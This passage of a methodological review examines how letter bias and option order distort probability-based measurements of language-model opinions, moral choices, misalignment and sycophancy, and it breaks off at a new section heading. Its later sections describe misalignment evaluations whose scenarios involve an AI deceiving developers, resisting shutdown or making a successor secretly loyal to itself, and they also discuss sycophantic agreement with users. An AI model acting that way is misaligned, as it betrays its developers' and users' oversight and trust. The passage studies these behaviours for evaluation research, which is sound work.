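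| Set-up | Cost | 0.6B accuracy | 1.7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 bits, two orders | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6 bits, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 bits, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |

Averaging over two orders at 6 bits beat one order at 16 bits while reading less weight data, but averaging over four orders did not make up for the loss at 4 bits. The 6-bit saving leaves out the part of each model that stayed at 16 bits. With that part included, two 6-bit runs read 1.10 times as much weight data as one 16-bit run for the smaller model and 1.00 times as much for the larger. A machine that processes all the orders together, however, reads the weights only once, so the extra orders add almost nothing to the total.

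Most of the benefit came from adding a second order. At 16 bits, it added 3.5 of the 5.3 points that the smaller model gained from four orders, and 3.2 of the larger model's 3.8. Two orders are therefore a reasonable choice for a quiz. For a stance score with four options, it makes sense to use all four rotations, because two would still give some options the favoured letter more often than others.

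Averaging over four orders still left considerable order sensitivity. With 16-bit weights and averaged probabilities, the original rotations and the reversed ones disagreed on 19% of the questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Khan and colleagues borrow the terms flip rate and skew from Ok and colleagues but calculate skew over all the answers, so their skew figure includes the effect of flips and isn't comparable with Ok and colleagues' figure.

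### Where position bias can still be detected

These are very small models, and position bias may be harder to see in stronger ones. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on five MMLU subjects using every possible answer order. According to Khan and colleagues, Tamba could detect position bias statistically only where a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

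The upper limit makes sense because, as Ok and colleagues point out, any question whose answer flips must produce at least one wrong answer. So if a model is right 99% of the time over all rotations of four-option questions, its answers can flip on at most 4% of the questions. The lower limit seems less general, because the smaller Qwen model was right only 49% of the time and 40% of its answers were still D.

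A model can get a near-perfect quiz score and still have a letter bias. If it knows the answer, its preference for that answer might be 6 in log-odds, which a letter bias of 3 can't overturn. On an opinion question, such as whether to close a city centre, its preference might be only 0.5, and the same bias would decide the answer. Researchers therefore have to check for letter bias on the opinion items themselves.

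Training can also reduce a model's dependence on option order. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's order-corrected answers, and Ok and colleagues cite a 2026 method, permutation-aware GRPO, that uses reinforcement learning. A model trained this way should need only one order per question. But the training changes the model, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to measure the original model's stance.

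## Opinion surveys and moral questionnaires after order averaging

Order averaging has cast doubt on a well-known comparison between language models and the American public. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 Pew Research polls, with 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. They gave each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with lettered options in Pew's order. They then renormalized the letters' probabilities, leaving out the option to refuse, and compared the resulting distribution with the answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups.

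Most of the options form a scale, such as "A great deal" to "Not at all", so the comparison has to reflect how far apart two answers are. Santurkar and colleagues number the options and use the Wasserstein distance W. This is the least movement of probability, counted in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. With N options it can't exceed N − 1, and alignment is the average over all questions of:

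1 − W / (N − 1)

If everyone in a group answers "A great deal" on a four-step scale, a model that puts all its probability on the next option, "A fair amount", scores 0.67 on that question. A model that puts all its probability on "Not at all" scores 0.

On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Models trained on human feedback were further from the public than base models were, and closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people than to other groups. The base model davinci scored from 0.768 for very liberal people to 0.792 for moderates, where a higher score means closer agreement. text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback, scored from 0.661 for very conservative people to 0.721 for liberals. It also gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All nine models were a poor match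 for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons.

### The American Community Survey study

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover facts such as sex, age, health insurance and income, and the Bureau's data contain answers from about 3.2 million people. The team tested 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, including base models such as GPT-2 and instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4.

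These questions are about facts rather than opinions, but "What is this person's sex?" refers to nobody in particular, so a model has no fact to report. A model that reflected the US population would still have very different answer distributions for different questions. The population divides almost evenly by sex, while most people answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months.

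The team averaged each option's probability over every possible order for questions with up to six options. They capped the number of orders at 5,000 for questions with more options and, because of the cost, at 50 for OpenAI's models.

Their measure of letter preference, A-bias, is the average probability of the letter A over all orders, minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. A negative value means the model is biased against A. In the earlier example about closing a city centre to cars, the model gave A a probability of 0.98 in one order and 0.88 in the other. Its A-bias is 0.93 − 0.5 = 0.43, close to the two-option maximum of 0.5.

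Normalized entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Normalized entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. Dividing the entropy by log k, where k is the number of options, makes questions with different numbers of options comparable.

With the options in the Bureau's order, the base models' entropy rose with the logarithm of their size and hardly depended on the question, so any one model had similar entropy on the questions about sex and about giving birth. The team traced this mostly to letter bias. Every model had a substantial bias toward the letter A, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to put nearly all their probability on one letter. Reversing the two options in the sex question could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with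 far too many women instead of far too many men.

After averaging, the base models' normalized entropy was about 1 on every question, whatever their size. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were generally still more even than the census, and the extra variation did not reliably bring them closer to the census. Instruction tuning seemed to reduce the distance only among models above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but was nearer to it than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

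However, entropy changes little near its maximum. A 60/40 split between two options, which would be a landslide in an election, has a normalized entropy of 0.97. A base model could lean that far on some questions and still look almost uniform by this measure.

### Reinterpreting OpinionQA

A model that always gives every option equal probability will seem to best represent the group whose answers are most evenly spread. The table applies OpinionQA's alignment formula to such a model and three invented groups answering one question on a four-point scale.

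| Group's answers (%) | Normalized entropy | Alignment with a uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 70, 20, 10, 0 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The scores rank the groups even though the model's answers contain no information about any of them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On the census questions, a model's similarity to a subgroup rose roughly linearly with the entropy of that subgroup's answers, both before and after averaging. They repeated the analysis on the Pew polls behind OpinionQA and on international surveys covering 60 countries. On these surveys, the answers of every model they tested were closer to a uniform distribution than to the answers of any group of people.

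In the Pew polls, people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics spread their answers more evenly than the other groups in their categories. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models matched these groups best. People aged 65 and over had the least even answers of any age group, and widowed people had the least even answers of any marital-status group. The models had matched both groups poorly.

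This explains the base models well, but it is a weaker explanation for models trained on human feedback. If a model gives Biden over 99% approval, its answers are far from uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could come from letter and order biases. But they left OpenAI's models out of the opinion polls because of the cost, so they tested none of the nine models from OpinionQA on OpinionQA's questions. Of the models they did run, the three with the most pretraining compute, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, did not fit the pattern before averaging.

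Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, and their results held. That check guards against findings that depend on one order, but it can't rule out this explanation, because if a model's answers average out to nearly uniform, the most evenly divided groups will still match it most closely.

### Three explanations for a uniform result

The simplest explanation for a uniform average is that the model doesn't favor any answer. This is plausible for the census questions, which don't describe an actual person.

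The model may instead be unable to use lettered questions. The base model OPT scored below chance when Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options with letters. If a model's letter probabilities don't depend on the options' text, averaging over every order gives each of the k options a probability of exactly 1/k, because each option appears under each letter equally often.

A third possibility is that the model favours one answer and averaging its probabilities has shrunk that preference, as when 73% for closing the city centre became 55%.

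The census paper's appendices contain some evidence that small models have trouble with letters. When the team replaced the label B with I, small models favoured I over A. The team suspects that models favour these labels because "A" and "I" so often begin English sentences. Labels such as R, S and N reduced letter bias somewhat but increased position bias. Trouble with letters is a less complete explanation for large base models, since the largest GPT-3 did much better than guessing on CommonsenseQA with lettered options.

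Shrinkage also looks like a weak explanation for the largest base models, because their answers were often close to uniform in the Bureau's original order, before any averaging. Letter bias could hide a model's preference for an answer in a single order by favoring a different option, but it would have to cancel that preference on many questions.

The appendices can't settle the matter, because all eight alternative prompts list the options. The prompts differ in other ways, such as naming the survey, addressing the model as "you" or presenting the question as an interview. In another experiment, models filled in whole questionnaires, with each prompt summarizing their earlier answers. A classifier could tell the completed questionnaires from real census records with over 90% accuracy, which shows that the answers were unrealistic but doesn't explain why.

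A better test would add control questions with known answers in the same format, such as "This person is a woman. What is this person's sex?" It would also average log-probabilities instead of probabilities, and repeat the survey in cloze form. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Control question | Survey question, lettered | Survey question, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
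| No lean | Correct | Near uniform | Near uniform |
| Can't use letters | Near uniform | Near uniform | May show a lean |
| Lean shrunk by averaging | Correct | Shows a lean | May show a lean |

The other two columns are easier to interpret than the cloze results, which would need their own corrections for length and wording. Averaging log-probabilities requires no new model runs if the researchers kept the scores from each order.

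### MoralChoice: undecided or inconsistent?

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents MoralChoice, a survey that includes questions similar to these control questions. It has 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. In the other 680, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life.

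The team gave each scenario to 28 models in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the actions. Several commercial interfaces didn't provide token probabilities, so the team sampled written answers and used fixed rules to match each answer to an action. The share of answers matched to an action estimates the combined probability of every wording that expresses it, which avoids surface-form competition. The team then averaged the six shares with equal weights, but noted that other weights could lead to different conclusions.

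Two further measures reveal what lies behind an average near 50%. One is the mean entropy of the answers within each form. The other, question-form consistency, is 1 minus the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence of each form's distribution from the average of all the forms. This divergence is a measure of how much two distributions differ. The two measures account for all of the uncertainty in the averaged answer:

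entropy of the average = mean entropy within forms + (1 − consistency)

The car question, with entropies in base-2 logarithms, shows the difference:

| "Close" in each order | Average | Entropy of average | Entropy within orders | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 and 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The first model is undecided in both orders, while the second is confident in each order but changes its answer between them. Scherrer and colleagues warn that confident but inconsistent answers are hard to interpret. Consistency alone can't show whether the second model favours one option apart from its letter bias or ignores the options' text. Averaging its log-odds over the two orders helps, because the average is about 1 in favour of "Close", whereas it would be 0 if the model ignored the text.

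Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. A model that does well on the clear scenarios can evidently handle the question forms, so its uncertainty in the ambiguous scenarios is better evidence that it has no strong preference. Among the models that were uncertain even in the clear scenarios, some gave answers that changed with the question form, and others were uncertain in every form.

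A few models still had clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios after averaging over forms and orders, so averaging doesn't always make answers uniform. GPT-4, two early Claude models and a version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed especially strongly with one another.

Later work has used these scenarios to compare models with each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) counts how often two models choose the same action, with the actions shuffled between A and B. Two random policies agree about 49.4% of the time. Shuffling may not protect this comparison from letter bias, because two models that always chose A would agree every time if they saw the same shuffled order.

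### The Political Compass with its options reversed

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". It places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in 14 languages.

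They renormalized the probabilities of the four answer labels and calculated the expected position on each axis. The test's scoring weights are secret, so the team reconstructed them by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. They ran each model under 300 combinations of language, instructions, label style and other settings. The combinations covered four arrangements of the options: the original, answer texts reversed, labels reversed, and both reversed.

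A model that always picked the first option, "Strongly Disagree" in the original order, would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis in that order, so it would look authoritarian. Its economic answers cancel out because agreement counts towards the left on nine items and towards the right on nine. Its social answers do not cancel out because agreement counts in one direction on 31 items and in the other on 12. Averaging over the four arrangements puts this model at the origin. A model that always agreed, whatever the order, could still score far from the origin after averaging.

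The shift of 4.36 points was calculated for a hypothetical respondent. For the seven real models with more than one billion parameters, the arrangement of the options had a statistically significant effect on both axes. Changing the language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

After averaging, the larger models were still mostly on the libertarian left. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, scored −2.73 on the economic axis. Its score rose to +6.94 when the prompt gave it a laissez-faire persona and fell to −7.42 with a Marxist one. These scores come from averaged probabilities, so letter bias may have shrunk them too.

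The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the origin with every persona, although its answers weren't moderate. Without a persona, 79% of its most probable answers to economic items were "Strongly Agree" or "Strongly Disagree". But its answers leaned left only 50% of the time, as expected by chance, compared with 71% for the largest Gemma model.

The personas serve as control questions. A model that stays in the centre when prompted to answer as a Marxist is probably failing to use the questionnaire, so its central position is not evidence of centrist views. Debevc and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their smallest model.

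### Parliamentary votes without order averaging

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) did not average over option orders in their main results. They asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions and compared the votes with those of the parties. The prompt told the models to respond only with "for" or "against", but also let them abstain on the Spanish motions.

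The team took each model's position from its written vote. The team used the probabilities of the two words only to measure certainty, dividing the larger probability by the sum of both to get a value from 0.5 to 1.

In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. The certainty of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini was usually close to 1, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of strong, stable commitments. Certainty in a single order is weak evidence for that, because the model in the car example was confident in both orders while giving opposite answers.

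Better evidence comes from five rewordings of the Dutch and Norwegian prompts, one of which reversed the order of the two answers. The two GPT models rarely changed their votes, while smaller models such as Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B changed theirs noticeably more often. The overall political pattern stayed the same.

A preference for the word "for" could still distort the comparison with parties, much as near-uniform answers distorted the comparison with demographic groups. A model that voted for everything would agree most with whichever party supported the most motions. Including a hypothetical voter that always answers "for" would show how much of a model's agreement with a party could arise regardless of the motions' content.

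Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that is less vulnerable to this problem. They attributed each motion to a party and compared the model's share of "for" votes with its share when the prompt named no party. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini's support fell markedly when the prompt named a right-wing party. A constant preference for answering "for" would affect all parties equally, so it can't explain why support fell more for some parties than for others.

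## Measuring misalignment and sycophancy by answer probabilities

Comparing two prompts or two models can cancel a constant preference for one answer, as in the experiment with party names. Studies of misalignment often depend on such comparisons. A misaligned model tends to act against what its developers or users intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether text about AI in the training data affects how often a model chooses such actions. They compared base models of 6.9 billion parameters with different training texts:

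- The unfiltered model's text was ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- The filtered model's text left out documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI, about 9% of the pretraining text.
- Two "upsampled" models had the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents. In one model's documents AI systems take misaligned actions, and in the other's they take aligned ones.

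The team measured the effect with 4,174 scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and a textbook on AI safety. Each scenario offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI, lists the actions as (A) and (B), and ends with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be a letter.

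Base models can be bad at answering multiple-choice questions by letter, as OPT was. Tice and colleagues therefore included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the last stage of every model's training. They asked each question with four prompt wordings and in both option orders, and averaged the results. Over the two orders, most prompts elicited "A" between 40% and 60% of the time across all the base models.

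The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios from the articles but not those from the textbook. In the last two rows, the documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end of training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Misalignment upsampled | 50.8 | 40.1 |
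| Alignment upsampled | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Misalignment documents at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Alignment documents at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 |

### How letter bias affects a misalignment rate

Asking in both orders stops a preference for "A" from favouring the misaligned action, but the preference still affects the rate. If a model picks the same letter in both orders, it picks the misaligned action exactly once. The question then counts as half misaligned, whatever the model's disposition:

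misaligned rate = share misaligned in both orders + ½ × share that flip

This formula applies if the rate is based on the model's most probable letter, which is how the team scored a separate personality test. If the rate is an average of probabilities instead, letter bias still moves it towards 50%.

The unfiltered model's 44.7% could therefore mean that it chose the misaligned action in both orders on 44.7% of the questions and never flipped, which would suggest a worrying disposition. It could also mean that the model never chose the misaligned action in both orders and flipped on 89.4% of the questions, in which case it would be choosing mostly by the position of the options, not their content.

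Rates far from 50% are more informative. At 9.2%, a model can have flipped on at most 18.4% of the questions, so it chose the aligned action in both orders on at least 81.6%. At 73.5%, it must have chosen the misaligned action in both orders on at least 47%. Flips can move a rate towards 50% but not past it, so letter bias can't explain why one model scored 73.5% and another 0.9%. Those two models were identical until the last billion tokens of training. Their scores also show that a model of this size can use the lettered format.

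The check on how often a prompt elicits "A" is useful, but it limits only the imbalance between the letters, not the flip rate that Ok and colleagues measured. Suppose a model picks "A" in both orders on 40% of the questions, "B" in both orders on another 40%, and the aligned action in both orders on the rest. It would answer "A" exactly half the time and pass the check, but it would also score 40% misaligned without consistently choosing the misaligned action on any question.

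That leaves some doubt about the 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues report that the unfiltered model had the largest order bias of their base models. As a hypothetical example, suppose both models chose the misaligned action consistently on 26% of the article questions, but reordering the options flipped the filtered model's answer on 10% and the unfiltered model's on 38%. Their misalignment rates would then be about 31% and 45%, close to the real ones. Publishing the actual flip rates would settle the matter. The unfiltered model also started from an earlier project's checkpoint, so the two models may differ in more than their training text about AI.

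### What the comparison between models adds

Comparing models on the same prompts can remove a bias that order averaging doesn't. In many of the examples that Tice and colleagues print, the aligned action admits a drawback ("even though this might...") and the misaligned one gives a reason ("since this..."). A model might prefer one of these styles regardless of option order. But if the style affects all the models' log-odds about equally, it can't explain why one model chooses the misaligned action more often than another.

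The individual rates depend heavily on the prompts and the averaging, so the claim that the unfiltered model is misaligned 45% of the time is weak. The claim that documents about aligned AI lowered that rate to 9% is much better supported. The rate also fell on the textbook questions, for which the team wrote no documents.

The evidence that documents about misaligned AI do harm is less consistent. Adding them throughout training raised the rate by six points on the article questions and by less than one on the textbook questions. The published standard errors are two points or less, but they measure variation across the eight prompts, not across repeated training runs. The team had the resources for only one run per condition. Adding the documents at the end of training had a much larger effect.

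The order of the models also changed after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the misalignment-upsampled model then chose the misaligned action on 26.8% of the article questions, compared with 41.0% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later.

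They also gave the questions to GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This is a good control for the questions because it shows that a strong model can tell which action is misaligned, but it doesn't show that the unfiltered model could.

### Animal welfare in full answers

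Scoring full answers in cloze form removes letter bias, but the answers' length and wording then affect their probabilities. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) used this form in *Assert, don't describe* to find out which features of writing about animals change a model's stance when it is trained on that writing.

The test has 50 prompts, each with two written answers. The aligned answer concludes in favour of animal welfare. The misaligned one acknowledges the same concern but reaches another conclusion, for example by accepting a trade-off. The two answers use almost the same words about animal welfare, with an average overlap of 0.94, where 1 means identical sets. The model's familiarity with words such as "suffering" therefore gives neither answer much advantage.

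Brazilek and Dunn had learned to control for vocabulary from an earlier attempt, in which they measured how well fine-tuned models predicted text about animal welfare. Two features of the training passages seemed to have strong effects, but the effects almost vanished once the passages they compared had the same vocabulary, because the models had learned the words rather than a position.

To score an answer, they take its mean log probability per token. The preference score is the aligned answer's mean minus the misaligned answer's, averaged over the 50 items. These are the results before any fine-tuning:

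| Base model | Items where the aligned answer wins | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48 of 50 (96%) | +0.774 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 48 of 50 (96%) | +0.594 |

A score of 0.774 means that the aligned answer's tokens are on average about 2.2 times as probable as the misaligned answer's. If both answers had 20 tokens, the whole aligned answer would be about five million times as probable. Per-token scores depend on each model's tokenizer, so the table doesn't show that Llama has the stronger preference.

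Brazilek and Dunn normalize by length because the answers in a pair differ by an average of 1.26 tokens. They report no results from summed log-likelihoods, but a length difference this small probably has little effect on the average. If the misaligned answer has 20 tokens with a mean log probability of −3, the aligned answer's mean would then be −2.226. Even if the aligned answer were 1.26 tokens longer, its sum would be −47.3, compared with −60 for the misaligned answer. The sums would be equal only if the aligned answer were about seven tokens longer. Single items can have larger length differences than the average, but Brazilek and Dunn have published the items, so anyone can rescore them with summed log-likelihoods.

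Sentence structure is a bigger concern. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that their aligned answers tend to be plain statements, while the misaligned ones are more often concessive, such as "Although animals suffer, ...". Base models might assign higher probability to plain statements after any question. Scoring both answers after a neutral string, as PMI does, would show how much of the 0.774 remains without the question.

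### Fine-tuning on assertive and hedged text

For their main experiment, Brazilek and Dunn wrote 100 pairs of short passages for each of ten features. The passages in a pair described the same scene with and without the feature. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the passages with the feature and another on the passages without it, repeated this with five random seeds, and compared the preference scores.

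On Llama, passages that made confident claims gave a score 0.192 higher than passages that made tentative ones. Moral vocabulary added 0.174. Passages with hedges such as "possibly" gave a score 0.142 lower than passages without them. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position from text that asserts it, and advise people writing about animals to assert one.

Subtracting one fine-tuned model's score from another's removes any advantage that an answer's wording has in both models, but fine-tuning can change that advantage. A model trained on hedged passages may assign higher probabilities to hedged and concessive sentences on every subject. The misaligned answers would then become more probable even if the model's stance on animals stayed the same. This problem most affects certainty and hedging, because these features resemble the remaining difference between the answers.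 A test could give the same fine-tuned models pairs of answers about closing city centres to cars, one plain and one concessive. If the scores moved there too, the passages had changed the model's style.

Comparing two fine-tuned models also doesn't show how either differs from the original. Llama scored 0.688 after fine-tuning on the confident passages and 0.496 after the tentative ones, both below its original 0.774. On this measure, both sets of passages made Llama less favourable to animals, though the confident ones had a smaller effect.

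### Deciding when a change is large enough

Almost any fine-tuning changes a model's answers a little, so researchers need a way to tell a new disposition from ordinary drift. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before fine-tuning, whether a dataset will make a model worse in one of 16 ways, such as deception or sycophancy. To check their predictions, they need a rule for deciding whether the model got worse in each of thousands of cases.

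They measure each kind of behaviour with 200 four-option questions, each with one misaligned option whose letter they chose at random. They sample 20 answers to each question instead of reading token probabilities, and estimate the misaligned option's probability as the fraction of answers that pick it. Their "base model" is the model before this fine-tuning, and in many cases it has already been trained to follow instructions.

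A change counts only if it passes two tests.

1. The first test compares the same questions before and after fine-tuning. For each question, the researchers take the change in the misaligned fraction, rank the changes by size, and ask whether the increases outweigh the decreases by more than chance would allow (a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with p below 0.05).
2. The second test requires the average change to exceed a floor. The researchers fine-tune the same model on six harmless sets of questions and answers, on subjects such as astronomy and music theory, and record how much the misaligned fraction changes each time. The floor is the mean of those changes plus K times their standard deviation.

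They choose K separately for each model, so that harmless datasets left out of the calculation are wrongly classified as misaligned at most 5% of the time. The second test is necessary because, with 200 paired questions, a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Suppose the six harmless runs change a model's misaligned fraction by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and K is 2. The floor is then 0.3 + 2 × 0.23 = 0.76 points, so a rise of 0.6 points wouldn't count, however small its p-value.

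Pairing the questions removes differences in how hard or tempting they are. Random lettering stops a preference for "A" from systematically favouring the misaligned options. But fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to use the letters. If a model chose the misaligned option 2% of the time before fine-tuning and always answered "A" afterwards, its misaligned fraction would rise to about 25%. This increase would probably pass both tests, although the model had become worse at multiple choice and not necessarily more misaligned. The harmless runs control for this only if they cause similar damage. Asking each question with its options in several rotations would reveal the damage directly, because the option the model chose would change with the rotation.

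The rule measures changes in percentage points, which makes sense for judging how often users would encounter the behaviour. Log-odds would be better for detecting when a rare disposition starts to grow, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% changes them by 1.8, while a rise from 40% to 40.5% changes them by only 0.02. But 20 samples are too few to measure such small probabilities well. An option with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of never appearing in 20 samples.

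Tice and colleagues have no such floor. Fully training one of their models costs about $35,000, so repeating each condition several times would be expensive. The final stage costs far less because it uses one billion tokens instead of 550 billion. Running several versions of that stage with unrelated text would measure how much the misalignment rate changes without new documents about AI. A change of a few points would make the six-point rise from misalignment documents hard to interpret, but it would be too small to explain the fall from 45% to 1%.

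### Sycophancy in base models

A sycophantic model tends to agree with the user's stated views. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested for this with prompts in which a user describes themselves and their views, then asks a question with lettered options. The score reflects how often the model prefers the option that matches the user's view. They reported that large pretrained models were strongly sycophantic even before any training on human feedback.

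The blogger nostalgebraist, in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), found this startling because a base model continues a document, and little in the prompt indicates that the assistant in the dialogue will share the user's views. nostalgebraist reran one of the tests, on questions about language-processing research, with OpenAI's models. The base model davinci gave the agreeing option an average probability of 53.7%, and the newer davinci-002 gave it 53.5%. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. But two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed strongly with the user.

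Readers suggested two explanations for the disagreement with Perez and colleagues. One was that the original prompt ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding those words moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%, a change far too small to explain the difference.

The other was that Perez and colleagues had counted the cases where the agreeing option was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. If a model gave the agreeing option a probability of 55% every time, the average would be 55% but the count would be 100%. When nostalgebraist also calculated the count, however, the results were very similar to the averages. The slight lean in davinci's average therefore can't come from a small lean towards the user in every case. It is still unclear why the two companies' base models differ.

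### Subtracting the answer without the user's view

An agreement rate uses only prompts that state a view, so it mixes the user's influence with everything else that affects the answer. Asking the same question without the view separates them. Suppose a model answers "Agree" or "Disagree" to the statement that cities should close their centres to cars, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Probability of "Agree" | Log-odds of "Agree" |
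|---|---|---|
| No view stated | 80% | 1.39 |
| User agrees | 90% | 2.20 |
| User disagrees | 65% | 0.62 |

The model's top answer is "Agree" every time, so counting top answers over the two users gives 50% agreement, or no sycophancy. The average probability of the option that agrees with the user is 62.5%, the mean of 90% and 35%. Neither figure shows how far each user moved the model. Subtracting the log-odds in the first row from the log-odds for each user shows that the first user moved it 0.81 towards "Agree" and the second moved it 0.77 towards "Disagree".

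In general, let s be the option that matches the user's view v, let o be the other option, and let q be the question. The shift towards the user is:

shift = log [P(s | v, q) / P(o | v, q)] − log [P(s | q) / P(o | q)]

Suppose log-odds are the sum of the model's own leaning, a fixed preference for one option's letter or wording, and the user's influence. The first two parts are the same with and without the user's view, so they cancel when we subtract. If 1.0 of the 1.39 above came from a fixed preference for "Agree", the shifts would still be 0.81 and 0.77. The two parts would not cancel in percentage points, where the first user moved the probability by 10 and the second by 15. Those two changes differ mostly because the model started at 80%.

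Rearranging the terms shows the connection with PMI:

shift = [log P(s | v, q) − log P(s | q)] − [log P(o | v, q) − log P(o | q)]

Each bracket is an answer's log-likelihood with the user's view in the prompt minus its log-likelihood without that view. This has the same form as domain-conditional PMI, but the null input is the neutral question instead of a string such as "Answer:".

PMI is much better suited to measuring sycophancy than to measuring an opinion, because a study of sycophancy needs to remove the model's own opinion. The neutral question is also easier to justify as the null input than "N/A", since it shows how the model answers when the user has given no opinion.

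### Biases that the subtraction leaves in place

A bias cancels in the subtraction only if it is equally strong in both prompts. Adding the user's view makes the prompt longer, which may change how much the model favours a letter. If the preference for "A" falls from 1.0 to 0.4 in log-odds when the user states a view, the measured shift will be 0.6 too low when the agreeing option is "A" and 0.6 too high when it is "B". Averaging each prompt's log-odds over both option orders before subtracting removes this error if the letter bias within each prompt doesn't depend on the order.

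Repetition is harder to deal with. If the user writes "I agree that cities should close their centres", a model may assign "agree" a higher probability just because the word is already in the prompt. A researcher could run a third prompt that contains the same words but attributes the view to somebody else, such as a newspaper columnist. If the probability shifts more when the user holds the view, the difference would be better evidence of deference to the user.

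Comparing answer probabilities with and without the user's view only partly cancels surface-form competition. The user's phrasing can change which wording of an answer the model is most likely to produce, and the measured shift then includes that change. The total probability on the listed options can also change. If it is 4% without the view and 90% with it, the two prompts hardly measure the same thing, so a study needs to report both totals.

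The measured effect also depends on the choice of neutral prompt. The users in these tests give both a biography and an opinion. Removing both measures their combined effect. Removing only the opinion isolates the effect of stating it, but the biography can still suggest what the user thinks. For example, a model might infer that a user who runs a car park opposes closing the centre to cars.

Even a shift free of all these biases can have causes other than sycophancy. A user's view can be evidence, and a model that knows little about a question may be right to move towards an expert's answer. Perez and colleagues themselves suggested that a base model may shift because internet text contains many dialogues between people with similar views, for example on Reddit. A base model that has learned this pattern will predict agreement between speakers even when neither is an assistant.

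## Whether the scores match the text a model writes

Researchers can measure a model's stance from answer probabilities without having it write anything. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) scores six fixed replies to each situation by their average log probability per token, counts the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice, and states that "No text was generated". People who use a model see only its text, so it matters whether such scores predict that text.

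### First tokens and written answers

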